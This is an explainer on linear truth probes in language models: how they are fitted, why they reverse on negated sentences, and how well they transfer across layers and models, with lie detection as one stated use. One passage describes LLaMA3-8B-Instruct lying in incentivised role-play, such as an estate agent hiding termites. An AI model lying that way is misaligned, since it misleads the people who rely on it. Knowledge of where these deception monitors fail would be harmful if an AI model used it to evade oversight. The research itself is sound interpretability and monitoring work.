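# Concept directions that change with context in language models: negation, prompt framing and language

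## Concept directions, linear probes and how they are tested

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. As it processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers have found that for many concepts, such as the sentiment of a film review, the gender of a noun or the truth of a statement, a single direction in the space of activations often separates examples that have the property from examples that lack it. They use these concept directions to monitor models, for instance for signs of deception, and to steer them by adding a direction to the activations and observing how the output changes.

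Both uses assume that the direction means the same thing whatever text surrounds it. For truth, a much-studied case, this assumption often fails. A direction that separates true from false plain English statements almost perfectly can classify them backwards when the statements contain "not" or follow an instruction.

### Activations and where to read them

A language model first splits a sentence such as "The city of Paris is in France." into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 entries. The model's 32 layers then run one after another, each adding its result to these vectors. The running sum is called the residual stream, and an activation is its vector at one layer and one token.

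Even a short sentence therefore produces a couple of hundred activations, and a researcher has to choose one. Studies of truth usually use an activation over the last token, here the full stop. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation over "Paris" cannot depend on "France", while the one over the full stop can depend on the whole sentence. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) give this reason for using the last token in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*.

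An experiment also supports reading activations at the end of a statement. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended with a statement placing Toronto in Canada and asked for a verdict, TRUE or FALSE. They stored the activations, then ran the same prompt with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto", swapping in the stored activations one at a time to find which ones pushed the verdict towards TRUE. Some of these probably represent the city, and others, at the very end of the prompt, already encode the verdict. A third group lay between them, over the last word of the statement and its full stop, and Marks and Tegmark looked for a representation of truth there. The largest model in the family showed this pattern for sentences about cities but not for sentences about Spanish vocabulary.

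Choosing which layer to use is harder. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) used layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B because the activations for true and false statements are furthest apart there, relative to the spread within each group. But Poulis and colleagues found that different kinds of statement separate best at different layers.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. Elhage and colleagues gave it its current form in 2022. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 5 papers using the phrase by the end of 2022 and 612 by the end of 2025. The strong version, that all concepts are directions, is false. For example, some models place the days of the week on a circle. The weak version, that some concepts are directions, is nearly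 impossible to refute, because a counterexample shows only that one particular concept is not a direction.

Lee and colleagues propose specifying the model, the place in the model, the concept and the dataset before making any claim. The choice of concept can greatly affect accuracy. In a network that learned to play the board game Othello, linear classifiers recovered "white or black" for each square with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but "mine or yours" with 99%.

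Applied to truth, the hypothesis suggests that one direction runs from false to true in every kind of sentence, so a classifier fitted on one set of statements would work on all others. This is a stronger claim than linearity, because a linear feature can also fill a plane or a larger subspace, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. In that case, there may be no single direction that works for every kind of sentence.

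*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for why a model that only predicts text would encode truth. True statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so a model predicts better if it represents which kind of text it is in. The paper's one-layer toy model first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false linearly. If real models acquire the encoding this way, it partly reflects the surrounding text from the start, which makes its sensitivity to context less surprising.

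### Three ways of finding a direction

A linear probe is a classifier that consists of one direction and a threshold. It scores an activation by taking its inner product with the direction, which means multiplying their entries pairwise and adding the results.

The simplest way to get a direction is the difference of means, which Marks and Tegmark call mass-mean probing. It is the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones. Half of this difference, computed within one context c, is the truth vector v_c.

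Logistic regression finds its direction by optimising a weight vector w and an offset b so that σ(w·h + b) is near 1 when the activation h belongs to a true statement and near 0 when it belongs to a false one. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Because w is chosen only to separate the two groups, it tilts to reduce interference from other features that overlap with truth. The result also depends on the strength of the penalty on large weights, and *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) leaves logistic regression out of its main analysis for that reason. Yao and colleagues add that a difference of means and a weight vector are different kinds of object. Doubling the scale of one axis of the activation space doubles the difference of means along that axis but halves the weight that gives the same score.

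Unlike both of these methods, contrast-consistent search (CCS) needs no labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wrote out each yes-no question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". They subtracted the average activation of each version from its activations, so that the probe could not separate the versions by the words "Yes" and "No" alone. They then trained the probe to give each version a probability of being true, using two penalties. The consistency penalty is the squared difference between 1 and the sum of the two probabilities. The confidence penalty is the square of the smaller probability, which discourages the probe from answering 0.5 every time. A probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" has a consistency penalty of 0.01 and a confidence penalty of 0.04, while one that gives 0.5 to both has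 penalties of 0 and 0.25.

Averaged over five models, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. The penalties don't determine which end of the direction is "true", so the researcher has to determine this another way, usually with a few labels. The search also returns whatever feature best fits the penalties, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) warns that this feature may not be knowledge.

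### AUROC and cosine similarity

Researchers test a direction mainly by applying it to new data and by comparing it with other directions. To measure how well it works on new data, they use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the share of all possible pairs of one true and one false statement in which the true statement scores higher. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A value near 0 means that the probe ranks almost every pair the wrong way round, so its scores contain as much information as those of a probe with a value near 1. Reversing the sign of the scores changes an AUROC of *a* to 1 − *a*, as Jayabahu (2026) notes in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, but somebody has to know that the sign needs reversing.

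Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors. It is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions nearly always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 indicates a clear similarity.

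An invented two-dimensional example shows how these measures can give different results. Suppose a model processes four statements in context A and four in context B, with the activations below.

| Context | Label | Activation | Score along v_A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | (4, 1) | 6.5 |
| A | true | (2, 1) | 3.5 |
| A | false | (1, 0) | 1.5 |
| A | false | (−1, 0) | −1.5 |
| B | true | (−1, 2) | −0.5 |
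| B | true | (−1, 4) | 0.5 |
| B | false | (1, 1) | 2 |
| B | false | (1, −1) | 1 |

In A the true statements average (3, 1) and the false ones (0, 0), so v_A is (1.5, 0.5). The scores separate A perfectly, and the threshold halfway between the two group averages is 2.5. In B every false statement scores higher than every true one, so the AUROC is 0. All four B scores are below 2.5, so the probe labels everything false and gets 50% accuracy. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the probe had found nothing in B.

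The truth vector of B is (−1, 1.5). Its cosine with v_A is about −0.26, so the two directions are closer to perpendicular than to opposite, yet the reversal is complete. Logistic regression without a penalty, fitted on the same four statements in A, gives the direction (1, 1), which also separates true from false perfectly in A but has an AUROC of 0.75 in B. This difference in B cannot be seen from the training data alone. The average of the two truth vectors, (0.25, 1), works in both contexts and puts all four true statements above all four false ones.

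Real models can also rank examples well while their decision threshold is in the wrong place. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of them did. The model answered YES every time, but a probe on its activations ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96. The model's final preference for YES over NO contained most of this information, with an AUROC of 0.89, and moving the decision threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

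### The original evidence for a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark's study is the usual starting point. They wrote statements that are undisputedly true or false, with each set following a fixed template: cities and their countries, Spanish words and their English meanings, and comparisons of two numbers. They added versions with "not", pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", and three less uniform datasets from earlier work. Because a "truth" probe might only detect probable text, they also built a control set of text that makes no factual claim and ends in either a very likely or an unlikely token. Truth and probability differ sharply in negated sentences. For example, LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in", although that makes the sentence false.

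Probes fitted on one topic often worked on another. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes fitted only on number comparisons, phrased both as "larger than" and as "smaller than", classified the Spanish vocabulary statements with over 95% accuracy with every fitting method Marks and Tegmark used. Probes fitted on the control set did worse than chance wherever probable text tended to be false. Probes fitted only on affirmative sentences did worse on negated ones. Later studies have found that transfer holds in a narrower range of cases.

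A probe can succeed on information that the model never uses, so Marks and Tegmark also intervened on the model's activations. They showed the model two vocabulary statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, then a third without a label. When the third was false, they added the probe's direction to the activations over the end of the statement and measured how much the model's verdict changed. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model calls the false statement TRUE as confidently as it does a true one. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-of-means direction from city sentences and their negations scored 0.85 on this test and 0.97 on the reverse test, which turned true into false. Logistic regression on the same data scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although it classified about as well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap between the two methods was much smaller, and logistic regression sometimes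 scored higher.

These are good results on a topic the city probes were not trained on. But in the smaller model, the difference-of-means direction from the control set scored 0.70 and 0.54 even though it classified truth poorly, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why. A direction's ability to move the verdict is therefore weaker evidence that it represents truth than it first appears. Marks and Tegmark also concede that simple, uncontroversial statements cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

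### What a "truth" probe may be reading

Marks and Tegmark studied whether sentences given to the model are true, while other researchers study whether the model's own answers are correct. Cencerrado and colleagues, as summarised in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), probed the activation right after a question, before the model began to answer. They predicted better than chance whether the answer would be right, though less well in mathematics than in trivia. A probe may also detect which answer the model is about to give, right or wrong. *Decodability is Not Causality* reports that truth probes applied to the activations just before a model starts to write can predict whether it will output True or False under instruction.

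The table separates these readings for a model that knows where Paris is and does as the prompt asks.

| Sentence | Instruction | Truth of the sentence | Coming answer | Own answer correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | judge honestly | true | "True" | yes |
| Paris is in Germany | judge honestly | false | "False" | yes |
| Paris is in France | judge wrongly | true | "False" | no |
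| Paris is in Germany | judge wrongly | false | "True" | no |

On the two honest rows, the truth of the sentence matches the answer the model is about to give, so labels from those rows cannot show which of the two a probe has learned. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes the same ambiguity in probes trained where the models answer correctly. On the other two rows, the truth and the model's answer are opposites, so a probe that follows the answer will have an AUROC of 0 as a detector of truth.

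## Why a truth probe reverses on negated sentences: a two-dimensional model

With no instruction at all, adding "not" to statements can be enough to reverse a truth probe.

### A classifier that fails on "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built an early truth classifier. They collected 6,084 sentences, about half of them true, on cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. The classifier, a small neural network, took activations as input, and they always tested it on a topic left out of its training. Its accuracy at the best layer, averaged over the six topics, was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA-2-7B, two small models from Meta.

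Hardly any of the sentences contained "not", but Azaria and Mitchell tried the classifier on two negated sentences, "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress". Both are false, and the classifier gave them probabilities of 0.03 and 0.08 of being true, so these examples did not reveal a problem with negation.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the classifier for a larger Meta model, LLaMA 30b. They tested it on negated versions of the sentences about facts and companies, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would be about 50% accurate. They then repeated the test after adding the affirmative versions of the test sentences and the negated sentences from the other topic to the training data.

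| Test sentences | Training sentences | Layer 60 | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, affirmative | affirmative, other topics | 83% | 82% | 81% |
| Facts, negated | affirmative, other topics | 41% | 37% | 37% |
| Facts, negated | all affirmative, plus negated companies | 53% | 57% | 60% |
| Companies, affirmative | affirmative, other topics | 72% | 77% | 74% |
| Companies, negated | affirmative, other topics | 56% | 46% | 43% |
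| Companies, negated | all affirmative, plus negated facts | 57% | 63% | 60% |

When the probes were trained only on affirmative sentences, five of the six results on negated sentences were below chance. The extra training data helped only a little, even though it included the affirmative form of every fact in the test set.

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifier had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not elsewhere. Their first candidate, "true and contains no negation", cannot fully explain the 37% accuracy, because a classifier that detected it would call every negated sentence false and score about 50%. The classifier must have used a feature that correlates with falsehood in negated sentences.

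Levinstein and Herrmann also tried contrast-consistent search, the method that needs no labels, on pairs of a sentence and its negation. The probes kept both penalties close to zero, but their accuracy was only 50 to 57%, and the lowest possible score for this method is 50%. In the last layer, they gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.035. The probes had mostly learned to detect "not", even though Levinstein and Herrmann had subtracted each group's average activation to prevent this.

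### Two directions instead of one

Bürger and colleagues explain the reversal with a model that has two directions. They approximate the activation *a* of a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here τ is the truth label (+1 for a true statement, −1 for a false one) and p is the polarity (+1 for an affirmative statement, −1 for a negated one). The vector μ is the average activation of the statement's dataset. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both polarities. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P has coefficient τp, so it points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

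Each dataset has its own μ, and the negated version of a topic counts as a separate dataset. μ therefore includes any effect that "not" has on all sentences alike, and the other two terms describe only how true and false statements differ. Four sentences about one Spanish word show how the signs combine.

| Sentence | τ | p | τp | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 'dos' means 'two' | +1 | +1 | +1 | μ + t_G + t_P |
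| 'dos' means 'enemy' | −1 | +1 | −1 | μ − t_G − t_P |
| 'dos' does not mean 'two' | −1 | −1 | +1 | μ − t_G + t_P |
| 'dos' does not mean 'enemy' | +1 | −1 | −1 | μ + t_G − t_P |

The truth vector for each sentence type is half the difference between its true and false averages. That difference is 2t_G + 2t_P for affirmative sentences and 2t_G − 2t_P for negated ones, so the affirmative truth vector is t_G + t_P and the negated truth vector is t_G − t_P.

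Bürger and colleagues estimate t_G and t_P by least squares, choosing the two vectors that minimize the total squared distance between the real and predicted activations. If the data contain equal numbers of true and false statements and of affirmative and negated ones, the best t_G is half the sum of the affirmative and negated truth vectors, and the best t_P is half their difference.

### When a probe transfers, fails or reverses

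Suppose a researcher fits a difference-of-means probe on affirmative statements, so that it points along t_G + t_P, and applies it unchanged to negated ones. Whether it works depends on the inner product of the two truth vectors. The cross terms cancel when this is multiplied out:

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_G is longer than t_P, true negated statements still score higher on average than false ones, and the probe transfers. If the two vectors are equally long, the averages are equal and the probe performs at chance. If t_P is longer, false negated statements score higher on average, so the probe reverses.

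In the invented example below, t_G is always (2, 0) and only t_P changes. The AUROC values assume that activations are normally distributed around their group average, with a standard deviation of 2 in every direction. The AUROC is then Φ(d / (2√2)), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution and d is the distance between the true and false averages along the probe, negative if the false average is higher.

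| t_P | Affirmative truth vector | Negated truth vector | Inner product | Cosine | AUROC, affirmative | AUROC, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | 3 | 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| (0, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, −2) | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| (0, 4) | (2, 4) | (2, −4) | −12 | −0.6 | above 0.99 | 0.03 |

As t_P grows, the probe gets better on affirmative statements and worse on negated ones. A very high score on affirmative statements therefore doesn't indicate that a probe will work on negated ones, and may even suggest that it won't. A probe along t_G alone would have an AUROC of 0.92 in every row for both polarities. It loses some accuracy on affirmative statements but also works on negated ones.

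When t_G and t_P are perpendicular, the cosine between the two truth vectors depends only on the ratio of the lengths, r = |t_P| / |t_G|:

cosine = (1 − r²) / (1 + r²)

The cosine is 0.6 when r = 0.5 and −0.6 when r = 2. If t_G and t_P are not perpendicular, the cosine moves further from zero but keeps its sign, so the ratio of lengths still determines whether the probe reverses.

The ratio varies with the layer. Poulis and colleagues found that t_P explains about 0.38 of the truth-related variance at layer 7 and t_G about 0.1, while at layer 12 each explains about 0.33. If these shares are proportional to the squared lengths of t_P and t_G, r² is about 3.8 and the cosine about −0.6 at layer 7, and the cosine is about zero at layer 12. The ratio also seems to vary with the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that probes fitted on affirmative statements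 failed on negated ones for all six topics in Llama-2-7B but worked for all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

### What the polarity-sensitive direction may encode

The product τp is the truth value of the sentence with "not" removed. For example, "The Spanish word 'dos' does not mean 'enemy'" is true, but its τp is −1 because "The Spanish word 'dos' means 'enemy'" is false. So t_P may encode whether the claim without "not" is true, before the model takes the negation into account. A model could first retrieve whether "dos" and "enemy" belong together and only later reverse the result. The lead of t_P over t_G in early layers fits this order, though Poulis and colleagues more cautiously describe those layers as capturing surface features such as polarity, and not yet truth.

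In a comment on an online summary of Bürger and colleagues' paper, Kretschmar offers another description of t_P. It is the exclusive-or of "is true" and "is negated", a feature that is on when exactly one of the two holds. Kretschmar connects it to work by Marks on how language models represent such combinations. The labels fit both descriptions, because multiplying the truth of the whole sentence by p gives the truth of the inner claim, and multiplying the truth of the inner claim by p gives the truth of the whole sentence. The model could compute either one first.

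Comparisons of numbers are a problem for the inner-claim reading. "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" contains no "not", so its inner claim is the sentence itself, and true and false comparisons should separate along t_P as well as t_G. Bürger and colleagues found that they separate only along t_G. They take this to mean that the model does not treat every statement as either affirmative or negated. Another possible explanation is that t_P reflects something narrower than the truth of the inner claim, such as whether two terms often appeared together in the model's training text. That could separate true from false statements about cities and countries or words and their translations, but not comparisons of two arbitrary numbers. The studies described here did not test this explanation.

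The comparisons also explain why Bürger and colleagues describe the plane by t_G and t_P rather than by the affirmative and negated truth vectors, which span the same plane. A classifier that first determined a sentence's polarity and then used the matching vector would have no suitable vector for a sentence that behaves as neither affirmative nor negated. In the equation, such a sentence has p = 0, so its truth vector is t_G. This may also be why Marks and Tegmark's probes, fitted only on number comparisons, transferred so well to Spanish vocabulary, although they studied different models from Bürger and colleagues.

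### Evidence for the plane

For a single topic, the equation would fit the group averages of any data, because two free vectors, t_G and t_P, can always reproduce one affirmative and one negated truth vector. The substantive claim is that many topics share the same t_G and t_P.

Bürger and colleagues tested this with six sets of statements: the locations of 1,496 cities, 354 Spanish translations, 186 chemical symbols, the classes of 164 animals, the home countries of 406 inventors, and 561 assorted scientific facts. They made a negated version of each set by inserting "not", and they also joined statements with "and" and with "or". Most of the analysis used layer 12 of the instruction-tuned LLaMA3-8B.

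They fitted t_G and t_P on five topics and measured the AUROC on the sixth. Along t_G it was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Along t_P it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, a nearly complete reversal. With all the topics together, t_G had an AUROC of 0.98. Logistic regression on activations with each dataset's average subtracted found a direction that separated true from false statements about as well, so t_G is not the only direction that works.

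Bürger and colleagues used a different test to find how many directions are needed to describe the data. They subtracted each dataset's average from its activations, then averaged the true and the false statements separately. This gives two vectors per dataset. In a balanced dataset the two are exact opposites, so each pair amounts to one truth vector. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on.

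One component explained about 60% of the variance for affirmative statements alone. With negated statements included, the first two components explained over 60%. Adding the conjunctions, disjunctions and German translations did not add a significant third component. The first component had a cosine of 0.98 with t_G, and the second had a cosine of 0.97 with t_P. Principal components are always perpendicular, so the angle between t_G and t_P must be between 64 and 116 degrees. The formula for perpendicular vectors is therefore a fair approximation.

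The two components account for only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations at this layer, which is expected because the activations also have to represent what the sentences are about. Even after averaging, the components explain only 60% of the truth-related variance.

To find out what remains outside the plane, Bürger and colleagues removed it. They projected the training activations onto the space perpendicular to both t_G and t_P and fitted a new truth direction there. They compared the result with directions fitted on the unmodified activations:

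- On the unmodified activations, a direction fitted on affirmative statements about cities worked on affirmative scientific facts and failed on negated statements. Adding negated cities to the training data fixed this and also improved the separation of statements with "and" and "or". Adding statements with "and" and "or" to the training data brought little more.
- With the plane removed, true and false statements about cities still separated, but a direction fitted on affirmative and negated cities no longer worked on other topics.
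- With the plane removed and statements joined by "and" in the training data, the direction again worked on statements with "and" and "or" from other topics.

The success within the topic of cities suggests that some features correlate with truth in one topic but not in others. Bürger and colleagues used equal numbers of statements from each topic to keep such features out of t_G. The result with "and" is harder to dismiss, because it shows that some direction outside the plane encodes truth across topics for compound sentences. Bürger and colleagues regard this direction as minor because it adds little to accuracy and no clear third component appears, but it is a reason not to treat two as the final number of dimensions.

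A similar plane appears in the base version of LLaMA3-8B and in instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA2-13B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Gemma-2-27B. The models come from three companies, so the plane is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

### A classifier built on the general direction

Bürger and colleagues turned the model into a truth classifier called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). In spite of the name, it does not use t_P to classify anything. It takes t_G and a separate polarity direction that points from negated to affirmative sentences, regardless of whether they are true. Training has four steps:

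1. Fit t_G and t_P together by least squares on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, and keep t_G.
2. Fit a logistic regression that distinguishes affirmative from negated statements. Its direction is the polarity direction.
3. Replace each training activation by two numbers, its score along t_G and its score along the polarity direction.
4. Fit a second logistic regression that predicts truth from these two numbers.

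To classify a new statement, TTPD computes the same two numbers and applies the classifier from the last step.

The polarity score is needed because affirmative and negated statements need different thresholds. Suppose that along t_G true and false affirmative statements score 5 and 1, and true and false negated statements score 1 and −3. The direction ranks statements correctly within each kind, but a false affirmative statement and a true negated one both score 1, so no single threshold separates true from false. If the polarity score is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones, subtracting twice that score gives 3 for every true statement and −1 for every false one, so one threshold is enough. The gap between the two thresholds is smaller in the real data.

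Bürger and colleagues compared TTPD with logistic regression, a difference-of-means probe with a fitted threshold, and contrast-consistent search. They trained all four methods on both affirmative and negated statements. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over training runs on different random samples.

| Test | TTPD | Logistic regression | Difference of means | CCS |
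|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic left out of training | 93.9 ± 0.2 | 94.6 ± 0.7 | 92.2 ± 0.4 | 84.8 ± 6.4 |
| Role-play replies, truthful or lying | 93.8 ± 1.5 | 79 ± 8 | 90.5 ± 1.5 | 73 ± 12 |

Logistic regression did as well as TTPD on new topics with familiar sentence forms, but it fell behind when the form of the text changed. TTPD reached 98% on "larger than" comparisons, compared with 90 ± 15% for logistic regression, and it also did better on statements with "and" and "or".

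The role-play test used 26 existing scenarios, each in a version with a reason to lie and a version without. In one, the model plays an estate agent who badly needs a sale, and a buyer asks about bugs in a house with hidden termites. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct wrote four replies to each version, 208 in all. Bürger sorted them by hand into 55 clearly truthful replies, 49 clear lies, 41 ambiguous replies and 63 that fit no category. The 93.8% covers only the clear replies. On the 49 clear lies, TTPD was right 91% of the time and logistic regression 57 ± 26%, so much of the gap between them comes from lies that logistic regression missed. On the 18 ambiguous lies, TTPD was right 59% of the time, below logistic regression's 68%.

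The model lied mostly when it had an incentive to, so a classifier could do well on this test by detecting the incentive instead of the lie. Bürger and colleagues therefore examined the replies in which the model was honest despite the incentive. TTPD labelled these truthful 82% of the time, and the difference-of-means probe did so every time. But there were only six such replies, and Bürger and colleagues advise caution.

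The clear lies and the clearly truthful replies separated almost perfectly along t_G, with an AUROC of about 1.00, so nearly all of TTPD's mistakes came from a threshold that didn't carry over from simple statements. The AUROC was only about 0.86 along the direction from logistic regression. Bürger and colleagues suspect that this direction generalises less well because logistic regression learns the direction and the threshold at the same time. The threshold also caused errors on simple statements. TTPD misclassified about 200 statements about cities, all of them false, although t_G ranked every true one above every false one.

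The algebra also suggests that most of TTPD's large advantage over logistic regression comes from t_G, which can be found by averaging over both polarities. With balanced training data, the average of all true statements minus the average of all false ones is exactly 2t_G, because the t_P terms cancel. The difference-of-means probe therefore uses practically the same direction as TTPD, which adds an adjustment for polarity. That adjustment improves results by about two percentage points on new topics and three on the role-play replies.

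The equation also predicts that contrast-consistent search will find t_G when it trains on pairs of a sentence and its negation. The two sentences in a pair have opposite τ and opposite p, so they have the same τp. They get equal scores along t_P, which the consistency penalty discourages, and opposite scores along t_G, which satisfy it. The method's 85% accuracy on new topics suggests that it often does find something close to t_G. But its results vary a lot between runs, and Levinstein and Herrmann's probes detected the word "not" instead, which satisfies the penalties equally well.

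Bürger and colleagues say their analysis shows that the truth subspace is *at least* two-dimensional, and that other kinds of statement may reveal more structure. They did not test whether intervening on the plane changes the model's output, so their evidence shows that a probe can read truth from the plane but not that the model uses it. TTPD does not use t_P, one of the two dimensions, and they note that in Gemma-7B a classifier that did could be much more accurate.

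### Any number of contexts

Negation gives two contexts, affirmative and negated. The same decomposition works for any collection of contexts, such as different instructions or different languages. Let v_c be the truth vector in context c, and let t_G be the average of the v_c over all the contexts considered. Then

v_c = t_G + u_c

where u_c is what remains of the truth vector in context c after subtracting t_G. The u_c average to zero by construction. With only two contexts, one remainder must be the exact opposite of the other, which gives t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P again.

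Any set of vectors can be written in this form, so the form itself is unfalsifiable. An experiment can show how long t_G is compared with the u_c, and whether a t_G estimated from some contexts works in others.

A difference-of-means probe from context c transfers to context d if the inner product of v_c and v_d is positive. For k contexts, the average of this inner product over all pairs is

|t_G|² − U² / (k − 1)

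where U² is the average squared length of the u_c. For two contexts this is the earlier result. Suppose the context-specific components are typically one and a half times as long as t_G. With two contexts the inner product is then −1.25|t_G|², a clear reversal. With five contexts the average is +0.44|t_G|², although some pairs may still reverse. Five vectors that sum to zero cannot all point away from each other as strongly as two can, so a two-valued context such as polarity is where a given amount of context dependence does the most damage.

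A probe along t_G can also fail in some contexts. Suppose three contexts have the truth vectors (2, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 0). Their average, t_G, is (1, 0), and a probe along it ranks true above false in the first two contexts but reverses in the third. The probe works in context c only if |t_G|² + t_G · u_c is positive. This always holds in the negation model because t_P is perpendicular to t_G.

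The meaning of t_G therefore depends on which contexts went into the average. Kretschmar asks whether Bürger and colleagues' t_G is an elementary feature or might contain a part that encodes, for example, the exclusive-or of "is true" and "is French". Training data in English alone could not reveal such a part, because in English it would always point from false to true. If t_G were the sum of a stable part g and a part x that changes sign in French, the truth vector averaged over polarity would be g + x in English and g − x in French. An English probe would then transfer to French if g were longer than x, fail if they were equally long, and reverse if x were longer, as with negation.

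## Where the reversal under negation appears and where it disappears

Bürger and colleagues measured t_G and t_P at only one layer of each model, so their results cannot show whether t_P is a lasting part of how a model represents truth or an intermediate step that later layers complete. If t_P fades, researchers can avoid the reversal by probing a later layer or a more capable model. If it persists, truth probes may always need negated sentences in their training data.

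### Reversal and recovery within one model

Poulis and colleagues looked for the reversal at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 1,594 statements that place a city in a country and as many negated ones. They fitted a logistic regression probe at each of the 32 layers on 70% of the affirmative statements and applied it unchanged to negated statements at the same layer. From layer 4 onwards, the probes separated new affirmative statements almost perfectly, but from layer 4 to layer 10 they had an AUROC of about 0 on negated statements. The AUROC then rose, and in the middle layers the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

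The shares of truth-related variance along t_P and t_G gave cosines of about −0.6 at layer 7 and zero at layer 12. The same shares also predict how well a probe should do on negated statements.

| Layer | Share of t_P | Share of t_G | Cosine of affirmative and negated truth vectors | Predicted AUROC on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.10 | −0.58 | 0.04 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.50 |
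| 16 | smaller | larger | positive | above 0.5 |

The last column assumes normally distributed activations, with true and false statements equally far apart and equally spread in both polarities. Under these assumptions, a probe with an AUROC of Φ(z) on affirmative statements has an AUROC of Φ(z × cosine) on negated ones. The table uses an affirmative AUROC of 0.999, so z is about 3.09.

At layer 7, the predicted AUROC of 0.04 is close to the measured value of about 0. The predicted AUROC of 0.5 at layer 12 is also consistent with the measurements, since the measured curve has to cross 0.5 somewhere between layer 10 and the middle layers. After the crossing, transfer depends on how much larger t_G's share is than t_P's. The predicted AUROC would be 0.85 if t_G's share were twice t_P's, and 0.97 if it were four times as large.

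This is only a rough check because the formula describes difference-of-means probes, while Poulis and colleagues used logistic regression and, in this test, fitted the probes on cities alone. The two shares also add to only 0.48 at layer 7 and 0.66 at layer 12, so much of the truth-related variance lies outside the plane.

The early results fit better with t_P encoding whether the claim without "not" is true than with Poulis and colleagues' conclusion that early probes mainly capture sentence polarity. That conclusion can't be literally true, because every statement in the affirmative test has the same polarity, so a probe that detected only "not" would score 0.5 there.

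They conclude more broadly that the two-dimensional plane reflects a transitional stage, and that Bürger and colleagues happened to study the layer where the two directions are about equally strong. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar sequence in LLaMA-2-13B when they plotted the activations for sentences about cities and their negations along the directions of greatest variance. In early layers, true and false sentences separated in opposite directions in the two sets. The two directions were roughly perpendicular around layer 12 and aligned in later layers. These plots come from a different model and a method that does not involve fitting a classifier, so the sequence is unlikely to be a quirk of one experiment.

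Marks and Tegmark explained the pattern with two features. The first, such as truth, correlates with the label in both affirmative and negated sentences. The second, such as a close association between two terms, correlates positively with truth in affirmative sentences and negatively in negated ones. If only the second varies strongly, true and false sentences separate in opposite directions in the two sets, and if both vary strongly, the directions are closer to perpendicular. In the two-dimensional model, the first feature lies along t_G and the second along t_P.

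### More capable models

If the reversal is a stage of processing, a model that processes negation better might leave that stage sooner. Bao and colleagues tested whether probes transfer better in more capable models. For each of Bürger and colleagues' six topics, they fitted probes on affirmative statements and applied them to negated ones. They counted a transfer as successful if the AUROC was above 0.5.

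The count was zero of six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in the base version of Llama-3.1-70B, and six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In the three smaller models, each instruction-tuned version had the same count as its base version. The larger model did better within both families, so newer training methods alone do not explain the trend.

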